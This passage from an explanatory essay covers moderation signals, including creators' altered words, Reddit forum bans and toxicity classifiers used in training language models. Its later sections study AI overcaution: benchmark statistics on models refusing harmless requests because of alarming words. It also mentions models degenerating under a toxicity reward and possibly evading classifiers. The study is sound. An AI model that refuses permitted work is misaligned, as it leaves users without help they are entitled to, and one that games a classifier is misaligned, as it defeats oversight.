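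The interviews show what creators were trying to do, but they cannot show how often TikTok makes such mistakes, because the researchers relied on creators' own accounts of their violations and had no access to TikTok's decisions. In Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun notes that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices. In Calhoun's research, people from marginalized groups expressed the most fear of suppression.

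Five of the creators thought TikTok had shadowbanned them, but three suspected that others blamed shadowbanning whenever a video got fewer views than they had hoped. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

### Rules that may not exist

Platforms keep the details of their filters secret so that people cannot use them to evade moderation. EFF objects that this leaves creators relying on folk theories about the rules. A study of captions on Chinese-language videos suggests that such theories can affect a great deal of ordinary speech.

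*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined 200,913 videos from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels that summarize films. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a larger following. Zhao extracted the captions from the video images, used a language model to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, and checked its output by hand. This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao did not count other kinds of substitution, so the results are a lower limit for these videos. The results may not be typical of other genres, since film summaries contain a lot of text and violence.

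About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained altered words. The rate for a topic is the share of its listed words that appeared in altered form.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Superlatives such as "first" and "most" | 10,082 | 1.8% |

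Superlatives are the oddest entry, because a narrator who calls something the first of its kind harms nobody. Zhao traces their inclusion to China's advertising law, which prohibits absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce the law against merchants, and creators seem to have extended it to film summaries, even though these aren't advertisements.

A vice president of Douyin has said that the restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that many of the lists of sensitive words in circulation are rumors. The company has an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't check it. Zhao found that creators largely agreed about which topics were risky, with more than 75% of the channels altering words in most of the topic groups, but agreed less about individual words. Zhao also restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools designed to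 check text for risky words before posting. Of 171 words that creators had altered, the tools flagged only 61. For words that creators had left alone, one tool produced 947 flags and the other 3,116.

A false belief that a word is banned can sustain itself. Suppose altering the word in a caption costs a creator 2% of a video's income because some viewers find it annoying, while a penalty would cost all of it. Altering the word is worthwhile if the creator thinks the chance of a penalty is above 2%, and a rumor may be enough to convince them. A creator who then alters the word every time never learns whether the ordinary spelling would have been penalized, and others may take the altered captions as evidence of a ban. A reinforcement learning agent that occasionally tried the ordinary spelling would learn that it wasn't penalized.

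Creators altered words less often in videos that contained paid promotions, although Zhao had expected them to be more careful there because they had more to lose. The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower overall. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the regression results show a rate 3.11 points lower, although Zhao's text describes this as an increase. Compared with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day, creators altered superlatives more often in promotional videos (3.0% versus 2.2%) and words about the police less often (1.3% versus 3.3%). They may have been following the written advertising rules more closely where those rules clearly applied. Zhao could not explain why they altered words on the other topics less often, and only 498 videos contained promotions, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

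The dictionary contains hardly any altered names of political leaders. Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects because the penalties are severe. The hospital cart similarly stopped making deliveries once the penalty was high enough. But film summaries have little reason to mention Chinese politicians anyway, so the missing names are weak evidence of avoidance. If Zhao is right, a study of altered words will miss the strongest effect of moderation, because people who stay silent leave no altered words to count.

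### Closing forums on Reddit

Reddit tried a different penalty in 2015, when it closed several forums for harassment, including one that ridiculed fat people and one devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. Their members kept their accounts and could still post elsewhere on the site. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each one with a similar user from other forums that the members also visited, based on account age, number of posts and the scores other users had given their comments.

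To measure hate speech, the researchers used a program to find the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from the rest of Reddit before the ban. Human raters then looked at examples of each word in use and kept those that people mostly used hatefully, leaving 18 words for the first forum and 23 for the second.

After the ban, the members who stayed on Reddit used these words far less. The gap in usage between them and the matched users shrank by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the second. With the longer, unfiltered lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Members were also more likely than matched users to stop posting (21% against 10% for the first forum, and 19% against 16% for the second). Some members moved into other forums, but the researchers found no significant change in hate speech there among either the new arrivals or the existing users.

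A word list is itself a signal. It misses hateful posts that contain none of the listed words, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge, and it would miss any new vocabulary that members adopted after the ban. There is still a reason to trust this list more than a count of banned tags on Instagram, where users had an incentive to avoid the penalized tags. Reddit banned forums rather than words, and the researchers chose their list afterward, so members had nothing to gain by avoiding those particular words. They did have some reason to watch their language, because moderators in their new forums might have removed openly hateful posts.

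A more serious problem is that the measurement included posts in the closed forums. Suppose a member writes 40 posts a month in the hateful forum, a quarter of which contain a listed word, and 60 elsewhere, 2% of which do. The overall rate is 11.2%. When the forum closes, the member writes only the other 60 posts and the rate falls to 2%, a drop of 82%, even though the member's posts elsewhere have not changed. The rate did not change significantly in the forums that members moved to, which fits this explanation.

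In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) make this criticism of the 2017 study and avoid the problem themselves. They examined a larger ban in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums, and counted only comments made elsewhere on Reddit. Former members of the closed forums used about 20% fewer slurs in those comments after the ban. The reduction remained when the researchers compared them with other users in the same discussions, so a move to politer conversations does not fully explain it. The most active members also wrote about 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit, which suggests that the ban did not drive them away.

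The two bans involved different forums, so the gap between 20% and the earlier figures is not an exact measure of the error. But 20% is the better guide to how much people change what they write when a platform closes a hateful forum. It is still based on counting slurs, so it also misses hatred expressed in other words.

Neither figure covers what happened elsewhere on the internet. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the fat-shaming forum's usernames on Voat, a rival site where users had set up equivalents of both closed forums. They conclude that the ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

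### Counting what people see

A platform can measure harm more directly by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It draws a random sample of views and has reviewers judge what each viewer saw. YouTube and Facebook have both published estimates of this kind. Posts count in proportion to their views, and because reviewers judge the whole post, they can recognize a violation even when a word's spelling has been altered.

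In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, suppose the platform removes all 2,780 posts that the filter flags, leaving 200 harmful posts up. Then suppose users respell three quarters of the flagged posts, harmful and harmless alike, so that the filter misses them. The number of harmful posts left up rises from 200 to 800, even though the 75% fall in flags, to 695, looks like an improvement. If every visible post gets the same number of views, prevalence rises from 0.21% to 0.81%, and a sample of 10,000 views would contain about 81 views of harmful posts instead of 21.

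The same change has restored 1,485 harmless posts, a benefit that prevalence does not measure. To measure it, the platform would need a second metric, such as the share of its removals that were mistakes. Reviewers could estimate this share by checking a random sample of removed posts. That metric would still not include posts that people never wrote because they expected a penalty.

Prevalence is still a proxy. Reviewers have to understand the altered words, which gets harder as spellings drift. They also apply the platform's rules, so the company can lower the figure by narrowing its definition of a violation, without changing what anyone sees. The figure also averages over all viewers. If 1,000 of a million views go to posts that promote starvation, prevalence is 0.1% whether 1,000 people see one such post each or ten people see a hundred each. The second case is probably more dangerous,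 particularly if those ten already have an eating disorder. A risk estimate would have to account for who sees each post and how it is likely to affect them.

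## Language models penalized by toxicity scores

A language model learns to write by predicting text, much of it from the internet, so it also learns to write insults, slurs and threats. To reduce this, developers borrowed toxicity classifiers from comment moderation, which score text from 0 to 1. Training a model to lower that score can stop it from writing abuse, but it can also stop it from writing about gay people or in African-American English, because classifiers often give such text high scores too.

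### What the score measures

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

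Like the classifiers that moderate social media posts, Perspective learned from labeled comments which words and phrases tend to go with toxicity. Its score is a signal rather than a kind of modeled risk, even though Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that the labeling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation, so a joke between friends gets the same score as a stranger's insult in the same words.

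The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, where a score of 0.9 would ideally mean that a text is nine times as likely to be toxic as harmless. If only 1% of texts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or about a 1 in 12 chance that the text is toxic.

### How the score changes a model

Developers can use toxicity scores before training, by removing documents that score above a threshold. They can also steer a trained model, either by generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest score, or by adjusting the model's internal state as it generates text. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, but it still selects for low scores.

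In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of texts, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and a classifier can help produce or label the pairs. For a prompt $x$, training lowers

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

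Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. The quantity falls when training raises the probability of the preferred text, relative to the original model, more than that of the rejected text.

Both kinds of training greatly lower automatic toxicity scores. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The probability of toxic output was 25.4% without intervention, 8.8% with the best steering method, 4.4% with a standard form of reinforcement learning and 2.6% with DPO. DPO also made the text more repetitive, reducing the share of distinct word pairs from 87% to 76%.

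Repetition can be much more extreme. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a toxicity classifier supplied the reward and nothing rewarded fluent writing. By the end of training, the model typically wrote text such as "member member". Developers usually prevent this by also penalizing departures from the original model, much as Laidlaw and colleagues penalized departures from a base policy.

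### Low scores and human ratings

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested filtering and steering on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered its training data with Perspective at three thresholds, the strictest of which removed 78% of the documents. To steer the output, they generated up to four continuations and chose among them with a separate classifier. They also tried PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state.

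The model continued each prompt 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Choosing among continuations | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest filter and choosing | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the result. Hartmann and colleagues object to this practice because a model then gets credit for reproducing the classifier's errors. Welbl and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate 300 continuations for each setting. The raters also found less toxicity, so the methods had reduced actual abuse as well as the score.

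After the strongest interventions, however, high scores no longer reliably indicated toxic text. Raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" was 4.1% for the original model and 30.2% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

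An intervention that lowers toxicity scores can raise the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the model hasn't learned to hide anything. Suppose the classifier flags 100 abusive texts and 20 harmless ones. If the intervention removes 95 of the abusive texts and 5 of the harmless ones, 15 of the remaining 20 flags are false alarms, although the classifier hasn't changed. Lowering the score further would remove mostly harmless text.

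### Text about and by minorities

The strictest filter also made the model predict text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss is higher when a model gives the actual next word a lower probability. It rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, and by 7% on the least toxic ones.

The increase in loss was uneven. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect associated with white Americans.

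Equal losses would not have shown that a method was unbiased. Suppose a filter accepts every text except those about women, which it accepts with probability $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then produces a text about women with probability at least $\varepsilon$ times the original, so its loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

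This comes to 0.14 for a text of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts one in a million. The strictest data filter added 0.17 on the least toxic documents. A filter that blocked nearly all text about women could therefore look milder on this measure than one without such a rule.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they detoxified GPT-2 with four methods, including PPLM and further training on harmless comments. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. GeDi, which steers a model with a second, smaller one, had the most extreme effect. At its strongest tested setting, perplexity was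 almost 400 times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, up from about three times as high before detoxification.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of real tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Quality dropped more when the prompt was in African-American English, and the detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject.

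They trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Real abuse also often names the group it targets, so a classifier learns to associate the group's name with toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English. Some of these tweets really were toxic, so the figures are not false alarm rates.

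### How a penalty divides between dialect and abuse

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive texts and 60% of harmless texts in a dialect, and training subtracts a penalty $P$ for each flag. For 1,000 texts in the dialect, the penalties divide as follows.

| Share that is abusive | Abusive texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of penalties on harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 300 | 40% |
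| 20% | 180 | 480 | 73% |
| 10% | 90 | 540 | 86% |
| 1% | 9 | 594 | 98.5% |

Abusive and harmless texts receive equal shares of the penalties when 40% of the texts are abusive. If training makes abuse rarer, a growing share of the penalties falls on harmless text.

The effect on the model also depends on what it could write instead. The average penalty is $0.9P$ for an abusive text and $0.6P$ for a harmless text in the dialect, so dropping the abuse but keeping the dialect lowers the average penalty by $0.3P$. If the classifier flags only 5% of harmless texts in standard English, switching a harmless text from the dialect to standard English lowers it by $0.55P$. Dropping the dialect therefore reduces the penalty almost twice as much as dropping the abuse, and raising $P$ increases both reductions in proportion.

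Now suppose a better classifier flags only 10% of harmless dialect texts. If 1% of the texts are abusive, 92% of the penalties still fall on harmless ones. But removing the abuse from a text now lowers its expected penalty by $0.8P$, while removing the dialect lowers it by only $0.05P$. A designer should therefore compare false alarm rates across dialects, because the share of penalties that fall on harmless texts can stay high even when the penalty gives the model almost no reason to avoid the dialect.

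### What remains inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked at what DPO changes inside GPT-2. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one steered toward toxicity, and trained the model to prefer the ordinary ones. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

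Each layer of the model adds vectors to its running representation of the text, and the representation so far determines how strongly it adds each one. Lee and colleagues had found vectors that make swear words and insults more probable. Training barely changed these vectors or any other parameter, but many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the representation enough that the model added the toxic vectors less strongly. A small edit to the model's internals brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

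In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Copying the post-training activity of the 256 most toxic neurons into the original model reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Copying the activity of all the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity, just over half of the total, reproduced 85% to 121% of the fall, based on the reported scores. The toxic vectors therefore explain only a small part of the fall, but the newer models' weights also hardly changed.

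Whether DPO removed the hazard depends on what counts as the hazard. An inactive vector can't hurt a reader, so the hazard has become rarer if the model writes less abusive text in ordinary use. Similarly, a hospital cart that takes the safe route is safer even though it could still enter the narrow passage. Signal avoidance would mean that the model still wrote abuse, but in a form the classifier missed. The surviving vectors are not evidence of this, but the experiment can't rule it out because Lee and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

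A low score after training does not show that the model has lost the ability to write abuse. The surviving vectors matter because later changes to the model's weights might restore the behavior. Removing the ability could also make the model worse at recognizing abuse, since it may need some knowledge of abuse to do so. When Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity detector on the internal state of their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a detector built on the original model.

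### Newer classifiers

Developers now also rely on reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, and guardrails, language models that sort text into categories of harm. Both have shown some of the same biases in recent tests.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on answers that a program had translated into African American Language. The models agreed with the preferred choice about 4 percentage points less often than on the originals, and all 17 gave the translations lower scores. The evidence from human-written pairs is weaker, with six models favoring the mainstream version, nine favoring the dialect and two showing no clear preference. Awkward machine translation may therefore account for part of the results on translated answers.

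Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined web sentences that at least one of four data filters had flagged. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91.3% isn't the false alarm rate for ordinary text.

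Checking one classifier with another helps only if they make different mistakes. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with a hate-speech classifier as the reward, then scored the results with that classifier and three others. All four gave the best scores to the same training methods, but two were trained on the same Jigsaw comments and could share a bias.

To get better labels, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked members of eight frequently targeted groups, along with outsiders, whether posts about those groups were toxic. The two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Existing detectors matched the group members' judgments 63.6% of the time, and 59.6% when the posts came with a surrounding conversation written by a language model. A classifier trained on the new labels beat the best existing one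 by 5.5%. Suvarna and colleagues did not use the classifier to train a text-writing model, so it is unknown whether doing so would prevent the losses that Xu and colleagues measured. The classifier would also still apply one standard to everyone. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) instead proposes adjusting a model's sensitivity for each user, without retraining the model.

### Rewarding a judgment of harm

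In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models using a commercial judge called Jev, which reads the user's request and the model's response and estimates the probability $p$ that the response meaningfully helps cause harm. On harmful requests, the reward is $1-p$. This is closer to modeled risk than a toxicity score is, because it is based on a judgment about consequences. However, it ignores severity, and $p$ is the probability that the response fits the label, not that someone gets hurt.

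Before training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 28.7% of harmful requests on a standard test. After training, it complied with 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another. Adding a reward for helpful answers to ordinary requests lowered these rates to 1.7% and 3.3%.

The researchers also used a second classifier to track harmful responses that Jev rated safe with high confidence. In the main run, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. They fell in all 11 runs with this reward, but usually more slowly than the harmful responses Jev detected, so they usually made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses.

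A yes/no reward from the same judge had the opposite effect. It gave 1 point when $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the harm that Jev missed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. As with a yes/no speed limit, the model earned nothing extra for lowering $p$ further once it was below 0.5. The yes/no reward also provided less training signal. The algorithm compares eight responses to the same request, and a request provides no signal if all eight earn the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability itself.

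These measurements depend on the second classifier, which also makes errors. Two people reviewed responses from late in training that Jev had confidently passed but the second classifier had flagged. Only 13.3% of these responses received a final label of harmful. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both labeled the same one of these responses harmful.

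## Refusal training: alarming words compared with likely consequences

A toxicity penalty applies to the words a model writes, while refusal training also involves the words a user writes. The model learns to decline requests for help with something harmful and to answer the rest. When a programmer asks how to "kill" a frozen process, a well-trained model explains how. A model that has learned to treat "kill" as a sign of danger refuses, although nobody could get hurt.

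### How a word comes to trigger a refusal

Developers usually begin by adjusting the model's weights to make it more likely to give the responses they want to a set of example requests. For harmful requests, those responses are refusals. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which a grader rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that both stages attach labels or rewards to the request and the final decision. The model gets no direct information about what would happen if someone used the answer.

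Suppose 1,000 training requests contain the word "kill", of which 980 concern violence and 20 concern computers, weeds or spare time. A model that refuses whenever the word appears gets 98% of them right, and only the other 20 train it to distinguish the word's meanings. If 90% of later requests containing the word are harmless, the same rule is right only 10% of the time. Adding more harmless uses to the training data would weaken the link between the word and refusal, but adding more examples of violence would strengthen it.

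Refusing everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so developers also have to test for refusals that protect nobody.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones. The questions come in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and historical events. The researchers also made 200 unsafe questions by changing a few words in the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They read every response themselves. The table shows only full refusals. A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

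| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Mistral's safety prompt raised both the false alarm rate (the share of safe requests refused) and the detection rate (the share of unsafe requests refused). GPT-4 did well on both measures, although it refused about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details. Llama 2 with its original prompt refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, often after correctly identifying the context.

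Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta has not published the data. They also warn that a good score proves little, because the questions are short, simple and in English.

Within a year, XSTest had become too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) responded with *OR-Bench*, which they could extend automatically. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and turn each request into five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, leaving 80,000 requests. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models had refused.

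| Developer | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 12.7% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement, for instance, left it refusing only 62% of harmful requests. The high correlation suggests that developers had mostly changed how readily their models refused, without making them much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

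The percentages in the table exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because the hard subset consists of requests that models had already refused. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten requests were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is roughly 1,450 requests, more than the whole hard subset. They would tend to end up in that subset because it was selected for refusals. The actual number is lower by their estimate, which puts the share of harmful requests before the vote below 10%.

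### Needless refusal in current models

The older tests of needless refusal no longer separate leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on prompts from ten public test sets. The models had little room left to improve on the older tests.

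Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* from 47 protein-design tasks, each in a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version (one with both legitimate and dangerous applications). Only the target protein changes between versions. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on the same 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the prompts are benign, so the model with the highest rate must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones.

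A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Weidener and colleagues also report Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 95% of harmless ones has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 detected dual-use prompts no better than earlier versions did, but its J was 65% lower because it refused more harmless prompts.

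*RefusalBench* sorts prompts by whether the target appears on an official list of dangerous organisms or carries a toxin label, so a model that reacted only to the names could get a high J. This is a weakness because the target's name does not determine the consequences of answering. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be a step toward an antidote.

Not all of these refusals come from refusal training. Nearly all of those from Anthropic's models had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the company's wider system rather than the model's own reasoning. Developers often run separate classifiers alongside a model. Anthropic says the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless uses out of caution.

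Cautious refusals can distort measurements of a model's ability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on text benchmarks, while Fable 5 refused so many that it ranked last on several tests. It ranked first on those tests when the researchers counted only the questions it answered. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the same model very rarely refuses needlessly on requests related to Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

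The old trade-off also persists in computer security. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

### How a request sounds and what would follow

Wu and colleagues designed a test, CB-Bench, to separate a request's tone from its consequences. Someone who says they punched a neighbor and asks about the penalty for assault sounds alarming, but the answer would not help anyone commit an assault. Another request may sound like routine research even though a full answer would help someone do serious damage.

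For each of 150 topics, the researchers combined each of two questions, one harmful and one harmless, with each of two background sentences, one alarming and one innocent, making 600 requests. The columns below show two error rates. The first is how often the model answered the harmful question with an innocent background, out of the topics on which it refused that question with an alarming one. The second is how often the model refused the harmless question with an alarming background, out of the topics on which it answered that question with an innocent one.

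| Model | Answered harmful question | Refused harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 18% | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 84% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17% | 46% |

None of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested had low rates of both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. They conclude that reasoning makes models refuse more harmless requests. The two Qwen3 models fit this conclusion, but the DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, which also reason before answering, do not. These models refused less than 10% of the harmless questions, and their main error was answering harmful ones.

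Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests whose tone and consequences matched, then tested it on requests where the two conflicted. In the model's middle layers, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but it was less accurate in the later layers. The model seems to have represented the consequences without consistently using them to decide whether to refuse.

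### Training on consequences

To change this, the researchers collected 4,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of answering before it responds. They compared training on these examples with training on two other sets built from the same pool of requests, one with general safety reasoning and one with only answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: answered harmful | Qwen2.5-7B: refused harmless | Mistral-7B: answered harmful | Mistral-7B: refused harmless |
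|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers alone | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Training on consequences made both models much less likely to answer harmful questions, but it also doubled Qwen's needless refusals and tripled Mistral's. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which reports fewer needless refusals. The XSTest results match the summary only for Qwen, which answered 70.6% of safe questions, up from 65.6%. Mistral's share fell from 70.7% to 67.9%.

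Still, the models became somewhat better at telling the requests apart. Qwen's two error rates totaled 87 points before the extra training, 84 after training on answers alone, 75 with safety reasoning and 70 with consequence reasoning. Mistral's totals follow the same order. Adding reasoning of any kind accounts for about two thirds of Qwen's improvement from answers alone to consequence reasoning, and almost half of Mistral's. The rest may not come entirely from the focus on consequences, because the model that wrote the consequence reasoning was larger than the one that wrote the safety reasoning.

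The extra refusals probably came partly from the training set, in which 60% of requests were harmful. The models also learned by imitating examples, with no penalty for harmful answers. Wu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on outcomes as a next step, but note that reliable rewards for it are hard to design.

### Safe completions

OpenAI had applied a related idea in reinforcement learning two months earlier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety policy allows. Its predecessor, o3, had learned to decide from the request whether to answer in full or refuse. When asked for technical details about igniting fireworks, o3 fully answered one wording and refused another that asked for the same information. A grader that scores the content of the answer should be less likely to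 treat the two requests differently.

Training begins with examples. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train on the result, so that the new model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples contain three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
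- a safe completion, which gives general information but withholds details that would make it usable for harm
- a refusal that briefly explains the reason and suggests alternatives

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

An answer that fully complies with the policy has $s=1$, a severe or definite violation has $s=0$, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative. The invented scores below illustrate this with a dual-use question.

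| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

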